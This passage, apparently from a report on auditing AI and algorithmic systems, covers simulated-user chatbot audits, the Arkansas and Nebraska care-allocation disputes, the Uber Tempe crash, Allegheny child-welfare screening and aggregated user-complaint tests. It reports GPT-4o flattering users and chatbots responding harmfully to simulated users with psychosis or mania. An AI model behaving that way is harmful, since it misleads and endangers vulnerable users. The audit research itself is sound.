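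Outside testers would have avoided OpenAI's mistake of dismissing a sense that the model was slightly off, because they had no launch to protect. They would probably have repeated its other mistakes. The same fixed questions would have given them the same good results, and users asked which version they preferred might also have chosen the flattering one. Outsiders also normally lack the usage data that helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days.

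### What changes after release

Some of what matters does not exist yet during testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that after release the mix of cases shifts, people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and new uses appear. The system may also interact with software and data sources that were not part of the test. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported a change in use. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and the company had not made this a main focus of its safety work.

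Audits also go out of date because the model changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An audit of ChatGPT completed on 23 April 2025 would have been out of date by the end of the week.

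### Simulated users with hidden circumstances

Testers can include some of the missing facts by inventing users they apply to. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system in which one language model plays a user with a psychiatric vulnerability, a chatbot replies, and another model scores the replies. Psychiatrists helped write 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or psychosis, with one of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The chatbot under test receives only the messages, not the profile.

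The researchers ran each profile three times against nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, for a total of 810 conversations. Scores for concerning behaviour were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania. They were significantly lower for psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things. In ratings of individual replies, the scoring model agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (correlations of 0.49 and 0.41).

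Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, which single-turn tests would miss. Part of that increase may come from the design, because the researchers told the model playing the user to try to provoke a failure and ended the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. The results show that these failures can happen, but give little idea of how often they happen to real people. The conversations lasted at most ten turns, much shorter than months of use. The researchers also tested the models without the memory and other features of the consumer products.

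Simulated users differ from real ones in how much they reveal about themselves. The healthy and vulnerable users in SIM-VAIL got different replies because they wrote different messages, so the chatbot had some clues about who was writing. A person who hides an illness completely may write just what a healthy person would. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later study of VERA-MH, suggests how much information about a user can get lost. Clinicians read conversations with simulated users and estimated each user's suicide risk. Their estimates matched the level in the user's script in 71.6% of 208 ratings. In the other cases, either the clinicians missed the scripted risk level or the model had played the part badly.

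Studies of simulated and real conversations have also reached different conclusions about whether chatbots are getting safer. In SIM-VAIL, newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. In ChatGPT users' health conversations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that, even without the user profiles, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The newer GPT-5.2 did better in two of them. The two studies measured different things, and people may have brought harder problems to later models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella still found the rise after adjusting for the type of question, but they could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period when people used it.

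Better profiles, more doctors and longer conversations would make these tests more realistic, but the tests would still cover only circumstances that somebody has thought of. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a minimum level of risk because 30 profiles cannot cover the variety of real patients. None of the 30 is built around a stomach ulcer, for instance, so SIM-VAIL would be unlikely to reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about fasting to people who have one. The testers could add an ulcer to a profile in one sentence once a doctor or patient had told them that it mattered.

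## Fieldwork and case investigations

Testers usually start from a list of inputs, groups or scenarios, so they can miss a fact that nobody thought to list. Interviewers, lawyers and accident investigators can find such a fact because they start from something that happened to a particular person and ask why.

For *Data Patching* (2026), Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use one institution's record at another. They asked who had issued the document, where the person had taken it and what happened next. Some described medical reports that another institution rejected, or qualifications that it would not treat as equivalent. The researchers first sorted these accounts by field, such as health or education. When they compared the accounts, they found that both institutions had often followed their own rules and that the failure lay in the connection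 between them. An auditor who examined each institution separately could have passed both.

A case history can prove that audits fail only if an auditor looked for the kind of harm that occurred and cleared the system anyway. If nobody audited the system, the case still shows that such a failure can happen and what an auditor would have needed to know. Three well-known cases, from home care, driving and child welfare, differ on this point.

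### Arkansas home care

Arkansas pays for carers to help frail elderly people and adults with physical disabilities live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The nurse asked about 30 questions before 2013 and more than 280 after that, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people in the programme. From January 2016, nurses still asked the questions but no longer set the hours. Software used the answers to sort people into 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

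The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that the federal government approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" to allocate care. The programme had room for 8,176 people, so when it was full the average group had about 350 members. The software had to assign the same hours to everyone in a group, whereas a nurse could have varied them from person to person.

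In May 2016 the state reviewed the change and found that it had cut the hours of 47% of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas. The state gave no figures for the size of the cuts. Seven beneficiaries who sued in January 2017 alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

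The first percentage is the share of people who lost hours, and the second is how much a few of them said they lost. Multiplying the two gives about a fifth, which is not a reliable estimate of how much the state cut total hours, because people with large losses are more likely to sue and the calculation ignores everyone whose hours rose.

Bradley Ledgerwood, one of the people who sued, has cerebral palsy. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that his paid care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. Ledgerwood contacted Kevin De Liban, then a lawyer at Legal Aid, and about 100 other people contacted the organisation within a year. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it.

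A federal trial in 2016 exposed the error. De Liban asked Brant Fries, the researcher who had created the grouping system, to work out which group one plaintiff belonged in. Fries's answer differed from the software's, and the state's lawyer admitted that the state had used the wrong calculation.

The litigation revealed that the software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. Hundreds of people got fewer hours as a result, according to The Markup (2020). Fries later told the state that the diabetes omission had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries, but he did not consider it an error, and New York used the same version.

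### Software errors and lost judgement

Neither fault involved an unrepresented variable, because the assessment recorded both conditions. An auditor with the specification could have recalculated a sample of files and compared the results with the software's. If the software was wrong for 19% of people, a random sample of 20 files would have about a 98.5% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could also have run a counterfactual test by adding diabetes to many different files. If the hours never changed, the auditor would have had good reason to ask why.

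This kind of check requires an agreed specification. For diabetes, the state would first have had to decide which version of the algorithm it wanted. The cerebral palsy fault was simpler because the vendor's president acknowledged that it was a mistake.

Only about 60 of the items in the assessment affected the hours. An auditor could have tested whether the unused answers helped predict who needed more care, because the state had them on file. The loss of the nurses' judgement is a different problem, because a nurse might notice something that no question covered, such as the departure of a neighbour who used to bring meals. Before 2016, the nurse could add hours for that, but afterwards the nurse could not change the result.

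Documented Arkansas cases in which this loss alone caused harm are hard to find. Ledgerwood's is the best known, but because he has cerebral palsy, the coding error could explain some or all of his cut. The nurses' decisions were not a reliable standard either. State officials said the old system was open to favouritism, while beneficiaries replied that the state had no evidence of this. To settle this, someone would have needed to compare both sets of hours with an independent measure of need.

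Even a perfect code check would have missed a third problem. The state chose how many hours of care each group received, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas. Even if the software assigned everyone to the correct group, a whole group could have received too little care.

In their accounts, the state, Legal Aid and De Liban mention no external audit before the lawsuits. Federal approval of the programme was not an audit of its software. De Liban found that the state had not even projected the size of the cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Arkansas is therefore a clear example of a software error that a routine audit could have caught and a plausible example of an omitted-variable failure, but not an example of an audit that missed either one.

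In May 2018 the court barred the state from using the method because officials had not given proper notice of the change when they adopted the rule. The court did not decide whether the hours were right. In 2023 the state agreed to pay damages and explain future reductions in detail, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

### The amputee with no "foot problems"

A story from Arkansas seems to illustrate the problem. In the version told in The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence*, an algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

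De Liban's original account was narrower. His list of absurdities in the assessments included an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. De Liban did not say that this answer had reduced the person's hours. Showing that would require changing the answer, recalculating the result and finding that the person moved to a group with more hours. No published account describes such a calculation.

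The answer about foot problems may not have mattered much. Legal Aid's partial list of important factors doesn't include them, though it does include pressure sores, several diagnoses, and needing help with moving in bed, using the toilet and eating. The form's questions about moving around could also have captured much of an amputee's need.

Even so, the story illustrates a weakness in forms. An auditor who sees only the answer "no foot problems" cannot tell whether the person has healthy feet or no feet. Whether this matters depends on the rest of the form.

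### A similar dispute in Nebraska

In July 2025, Nebraska began assessing people with developmental disabilities using tools from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas assessment. Each assessment produces an index of how much support a person needs compared with the average, and the index determines that person's funding tier. By May 2026, the state had approved 4,570 reassessments, of which 24% raised the person's tier and 17% lowered it, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026).

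The department argues that some reductions were overdue. Under the old system, it reassessed people only when their care team asked, and families had little reason to ask when someone's needs had fallen. That may be true of many people, but not all. Lehn Straub told reporters that his son Doug's abilities had not changed for decades. Doug, who is 45, cannot speak or walk, breathes through a tube in his neck and depends on others for all his care. After the new assessment, he dropped from the high tier to the intermediate one and lost his individual aide at his day programme, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*.

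The assessor had marked behavioural symptoms such as wandering and verbal abuse as "not present". Lehn Straub objected that Doug could not do these things because he could not speak, walk or control his movements. This case closely resembles the amputee story and calls for the same caution. During the appeal, the family's lawyer asked whether the changes under discussion would return Doug to the high tier, and officials said no. His scores for daily activities and cognition already showed the most severe impairment. His lower tier may therefore result from how the index combines the answers, rather than from the "not present" answers themselves.

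Parents have also found what appear to be ordinary copying mistakes. In September 2026, Carol Salber and Tori Sorensen, both mental health professionals with children in the programme, told a state committee that officials had made several typing errors when copying interRAI's index table. Anyone with both tables can check this claim. Salber and Sorensen calculated that such errors could give one person almost $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). The department said it would review their concerns.

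A complaint about family care is harder to check from a table. Several parents told the committee that their children got less funding because the children lived at home. Nancy Enstrom, who is 74 and cares for her 51-year-old daughter, said officials had told her that her daughter would be in the top tier if she lived elsewhere. Counting a parent's unpaid work as support may be reasonable while the parent can do it, but a record that help is available may not show that the parent is exhausted or nearly unable to continue.

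Nebraska may soon provide a better test of external audits than Arkansas did. The state has invited bids for an outside review of the tool and expects the results in spring 2027. The planned work includes analysing existing assessment and budget data and comparing Nebraska's methods with those of other states, but the department's description does not mention visits to recipients. Reviewers working only from the existing data could find copying errors, but they would be unlikely to learn why "not present" was misleading for Doug Straub.

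The outcome matters beyond Nebraska because Ohio and Indiana are also introducing the tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026).

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had interpreted her.

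The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned most objects a likely goal. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed.

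The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes in classification and predicted path:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
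| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required harder braking or steering than the design allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do so that the car wouldn't react violently to false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

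The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its design limited braking to 7 m/s² and the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The radar had first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the software lost about three and a half seconds in which a correct prediction would have allowed a full stop.

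The sensors had therefore supplied enough information. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software repeatedly discarded them. It also had no suitable interpretation of what it detected because, according to the NTSB, its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), qualifies this slightly. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that one would cross the road if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian and used their observed speed, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

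### Why tests based on the software's categories would miss this

If testers wrote one scenario for each situation the software was built to expect, such as a car or cyclist in a lane, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a stationary object, the software could pass every test without anyone discovering how it would respond to a person pushing a bicycle across a traffic lane. Testers might even mark a wrong prediction as right if they adopted the software's assumptions, such as that a bicycle in a lane will continue along it.

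More tests of the same kind would not have helped, but a tester with an independent list of situations could have found the problem without access to the code. One trial on a closed track, with a dummy and a bicycle crossing away from a crosswalk, might have been enough. In this way Tempe differs from the home-care example, where people's files were identical and no query could show who needed more help.

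Someone who visited the site would have found clues that pedestrians crossed there. The median had brick paths that looked like walkways, and four signs told pedestrians not to cross, which is reasonable evidence that somebody expected them to. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on that stretch of road, which has no sidewalks. A nearby musical event probably raised the numbers.

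Accident records would have been less useful. They showed no pedestrian injuries or deaths at the site in the previous ten years. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but none involved an Uber car hitting a person. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and in two others, a passing pedestrian had damaged a stationary car.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. When the company replayed the crash's sensor data through a later version, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Because engineers already knew about this crash when they made the changes, the replay could not show how the new version would handle a situation nobody had anticipated.

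The software's missing hypothesis was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight.

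The Tempe crash shows how a missing category can contribute to a death, but it does not show how an external audit can overlook one, because the NTSB reports describe no external audit of the software before the crash. There were no federal safety standards or assessment protocols for automated driving systems, and Arizona did not require developers to get approval through a safety review. Uber commissioned a voluntary external review only after the crash.

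### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since 2016, workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data, including criminal records and past contact with child-welfare services, into a single risk score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), workers can also consult those records, and they know what the caller has said.

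A caller might mention that a violent relative moved out last week. The worker could take this into account immediately, while the administrative records might still place the relative in the home. The records may also show an earlier investigation that the caller knows nothing about, which is one reason the county introduced the score.

The tool estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, as a proxy for long-term maltreatment. *AI Mismatches* (2025) reports that workers concentrate instead on whether the child is safe now.

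In 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues published a study of workers who had to weigh a tool's long-term predictions against their own view of immediate safety. They interviewed staff and carried out contextual inquiries, watching people work and asking about decisions as they made them. According to a summary in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool and were unsure how to combine its predictions with their own judgment. An auditor who tested only the tool's score would not have discovered this confusion. However, interviews are limited evidence of what a model leaves out, because workers who know little about the model may be wrong about this.

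Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues combined interviews with an analysis of the county's decisions. They concluded that workers had reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced on its own. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the calculations. The new figures appear in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

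| Decisions | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone, if the county investigated every child rated high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The smaller gap does not by itself show that workers knew something useful. If they had followed the tool in a random 40% of cases and investigated a random 38% of children in the rest, they would have investigated about 50% of Black children and 43% of white children, almost exactly the real figures. Random decisions shrink gaps between groups because they don't depend on any facts about the case, including how much danger the child is in.

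The interviews give one reason to reject that explanation, since workers described weighing the whole situation and correcting for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Another reason comes from a technical fault that made the tool show incorrect scores for some children for a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers must have used other information, though it could have come from the administrative records as well as from the call. Statistical tests can examine more generally whether experts have information that a model lacks.

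### Whether staff judgement adds error

Workers' extra information does not guarantee better decisions. Before the tool existed, workers investigated Black children more often than white children, and Stapleton and colleagues cite earlier research that found racial disparities in child-welfare decisions made without algorithms. Some of the gap could reflect differences in need, so the gap alone does not establish how much of it was error.

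*AI Mismatches* warns that the Allegheny tool contains bias from welfare workers, whose past decisions helped shape its data, and that this bias may disadvantage poor families and some racial or ethnic groups.

It is unclear whether the tool alone or workers using it were more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. The researchers withdrew their conclusion that the tool was more accurate.

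The reversal shows the value of talking to people who know the records. County employees told the researchers that one field identifying children contained errors and redundant entries, and that another was better for excluding families with active cases. The tool and the workers' decisions were the same in both analyses, but the number of children in the main comparison fell from 51,750 to 35,697. The apparent increase of about 10 percentage points in investigations after the tool's introduction disappeared.

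Accuracy in this study also meant correctly predicting the tool's own target. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to judging people at a game they are not playing. A worker who sends a family help that prevents a foster placement may have made a good decision, but the later record would make the original concern look mistaken.

Unlike Arkansas and Tempe, Allegheny County had commissioned an outside evaluation. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, then at Stanford, evaluated the tool's impact in 2019. An impact evaluation measures what changed when the county adopted the tool, not what the score leaves out, so this was not an audit that missed an omitted-variable failure. The later fieldwork also did not identify any group of children whom the evaluation had wrongly declared safe. The Allegheny case is mainly evidence that workers had relevant information outside the score, although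 it is unclear whether using that information made their decisions more accurate.

### The limits of interviews, lawsuits and investigations

Fieldwork can show that a variable is missing long before it can show how common the problem is. Rahman and colleagues recruited only people who had had trouble with their records, partly by asking participants to tell others about the study. This was a sensible way to find different kinds of failure, but it could not show what share of Bangladeshis had the problem, because people whose records worked were not eligible.

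Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid of Arkansas had previously received at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. Legal Aid inferred that the most severely disabled people had suffered the worst cuts. This may be correct, but people with large cuts also had the strongest reason to call a lawyer.

Findings from fieldwork in one place may not apply elsewhere. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could override the score in many cases, but Arkansas's nurses could not, so interviews there would reveal little about how staff behave under Arkansas's rules. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues for observing workplaces directly, because time pressure, scarce resources and organisational rules affect how people use an algorithm. These conditions can also differ between offices.

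Investigators also know the outcome. After the Tempe crash, a person crossing away from a crosswalk seems an obvious test case. Before the crash, it would have been one entry on a long list of situations, many of which never caused an accident. An investigator can fairly criticise Uber for omitting something so ordinary, but it is less fair to assume that every missing variable was as easy to foresee.

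In a lawsuit, lawyers can compel an organisation to hand over documents and make its officials answer questions, powers that most auditors lack. In Idaho, families challenged a formula that had cut budgets for people with developmental disabilities. Eppink (2023), a lawyer who helped bring the case, told a US Senate committee that the lawsuit revealed the state had built the formula from corrupt data and used inputs it had never validated. But more than seven years after winning in court, the families were still litigating.

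Access through the courts can also end before anyone has understood the system. To settle a lawsuit over software that rated teachers, the school district in Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The settlement ended the case before the plaintiffs had full access to the software, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). Litigation can also delay the checks that would show whether a formula works. In the Idaho case, lawyers advised officials to stop testing or improving the formula while the lawsuit continued.

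Auditors can reduce some of these problems by using interviews to find a variable and a random sample to measure it. In Nebraska, for instance, they could ask families what the assessment had missed. If several mentioned that an ageing parent could barely continue providing care, auditors could then visit 200 randomly chosen recipients and ask each of them about it. If ten had this problem, the best estimate would be that 5% of recipients did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The auditors would still need to establish whether those ten people were receiving too little help, but they would no longer rely only on the families who had complained.

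## Reports from users and affected people

A user report is an account of a bad experience with a particular system, written by someone the system affected. Auditors receive these reports unasked, while interviewers have to look for people the system has failed. The writer may also know the fact that the system could not record. But auditors can learn little from a single report about how common a failure is, so researchers have worked on ways to combine many reports.

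### How users notice failures

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title phrase for the ways people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it. The paper collects 15 cases and examines four closely.

The best-known reports began on Twitter in September 2020, when a user posted a picture of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's software, which cropped pictures for previews, showed only the lighter-skinned man. The user flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the colours of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, but swapping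 the ties made no difference. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, and later promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations of marks and warned readers in the text of their reviews, since they could not message one another. The site later lowered the minimum score to 1.

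An auditor could have found both faults with ordinary queries, so neither depended on an unrepresented variable. Users found them first because they had a reason to look. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to "situated knowledge", which people gain by using a system in a particular setting. They cite a company team that spent months checking its image-captioning software for gender and racial bias. After release, the team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Someone who worships at a mosque or synagogue would see that mistake at once, but a tester comparing results by sex and race could easily miss it.

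Users can also be wrong, or at least unable to prove that they are right. From 2011, business owners accused Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's forums, where others suggested the filter was reacting to reviewers with few friends or no profile picture. The owners' lawsuits failed, and nobody established that the filter was biased. Yet the dispute drew far more publicity than the proven fault at Booking.com. Attention was uneven at Twitter too. In January 2019, a user pointed out that the cropping software had cut off the heads of two women in a picture but kept those of two men, and hardly anyone responded. Because Shen and colleagues selected prominent cases, their study cannot show how often users miss a problem.

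Some complaints need only one example, such as Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas", but others require a comparison between users. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson noticed that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had a higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Most applicants can't make such a comparison at home, which is a good reason to collect reports in one place.

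### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues, who studied the online complaints about GPT-4o, propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by a particular system submit accounts of specific experiences. An administrator combines these accounts over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain results trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version.

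The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can repair the system quickly but can also keep the findings quiet. An outsider can apply public or legal pressure, but may know little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

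Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, mostly collect events reported in the news and cover all AI systems. One entry describes police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. Counting the entries shows roughly how often different kinds of event make the news, but not how one system treats its users. Bug bounties, which reward people for finding faults, usually deal with each fault separately.

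Anthropic's Clio is closer to the proposal because it covers one system, the chatbot Claude, and sorts chat transcripts into clusters to find patterns nobody specified in advance. But it analyses conversations whether or not anyone was unhappy with them, and a transcript usually ends before the user acts on the advice. A user's report could include what happened afterwards, for example that they fasted on a chatbot's recommendation and ended up in hospital.

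Two US government schemes show the value of aggregating reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond, but the scheme concentrates on individual cases. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, though Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. By contrast, officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several real ones this way.

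Individual follow-up still matters, because a report may describe a misunderstanding. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how staff investigated more than 100 comments on Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into a medical records system. In one case, they changed the software's instructions so that it distinguished past from current medication orders. In another, the software was working as designed, but a clinician had expected it to fill in a field automatically. In the most worrying case, one patient's data contaminated another's, and the cause remained unclear.

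### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of people

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms unusually often. The test needs only voluntary complaints and each group's share of everyone the system affects.

Let $\mu_G^0$ be group $G$'s share of the affected population and $\mu_G$ its share of the reports. Let $\rho$ be the number of reports per harmful event in the whole population, and $\rho_G$ the same figure for the group. If $RR_G$ is the group's risk of harm divided by the average risk, then

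$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = RR_G \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}.$$

A group can therefore be over-represented because it suffers more harm, because it reports more readily, or both. If the administrator is willing to assume that $\rho_G$ is at most $b$ times $\rho$, the relative risk must be at least

$$RR_G \ge \frac{\mu_G/\mu_G^0}{b}.$$

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants but sends 17.5% of the reports, which is 1.75 times its expected share. If no group over-reports by more than 25% ($b = 1.25$), this group's risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average.

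Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator will want to check for a problem after each one. Repeating an ordinary significance test that often would produce too many false alarms. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues propose avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. For each group, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

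$$1 + \lambda\,(I - \beta\mu_G^0),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the degree of over-representation the test is looking for, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet.

If the group's share of reports is at most $\beta\mu_G^0$, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $K$ dollars is at most $1/K$. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, the test flags a group when its gambler reaches $290.

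For example, if a group makes up 10% of the population, $\beta$ is 1.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If 15% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If 30% do, the money typically grows by about 7% per report and reaches $290 after roughly 80 reports.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

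Dai and colleagues ran their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. A quicker test flagged the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports, but it offers only approximate protection against false alarms.

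Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, although they point out that case reports in early 2021 could have prompted officials to look for it too. The variables that turned out to matter, age and sex, were also ones that VAERS recorded.

The mortgage study had no real complaints to analyse, so the researchers simulated them. They used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest US lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, then varied which rejected applicants were most likely to complain. The betting test gave these averages over 100 random orderings of the reports:

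| Who reports refusals | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test generally found groups with a substantially higher risk, even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm. The quicker test was less dependable. When $\beta$ was 1.6 and most complaints came from people with poor ratios, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

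The simulation does not establish that the refusals were wrong. A lender might have had another reason to reject someone with a healthy ratio.

### When the reporting form has the same gaps

The test can compare only groups that the administrator can define from recorded attributes. If the reporting form has the same fields as the system, it also can't record the variables the system lacks.

In the home-care example, 200 of 2,000 recipients received too little care because they woke up confused at night, which the assessment form could not record. Suppose 30% of these 200 complain, using a form that asks only for the details already in their files. If the need is evenly split between groups A and B, each group sends 30 reports. Each group makes up half the population, so neither is over-represented among the complaints.

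If 160 of the 200 people are in group A, that group sends 48 of the 60 reports, or 1.6 times its expected share. That would be a good reason to investigate, but investigators still couldn't tell from the reports what group A was missing.

A free-text box could supply the explanation. Suppose 50 of the 60 people mention confusion at night. The auditor then knows which variable to investigate but cannot yet run the test, because nobody has recorded how many recipients wake up confused. The auditor could estimate that number by visiting a random sample of recipients. If one in ten wakes up confused, this group sends about 8.3 times its expected share of reports. Even if its members were three times as likely to complain as the average recipient, their risk would still be about 2.8 times the average.

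Free text is harder to count, however. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments from doctors using software that drafts notes of medical appointments. A doctor who was in the room can recognise a wrong dose or a symptom attributed to the wrong person, even when the note reads well. The researchers used software to sort 467 comments from 50,123 appointments by theme. The first attempt left 148 comments unsorted, although they clearly contained safety problems. The themes became clearer after the researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety. Medication errors were then the largest theme, at 18.5% of the remaining comments.

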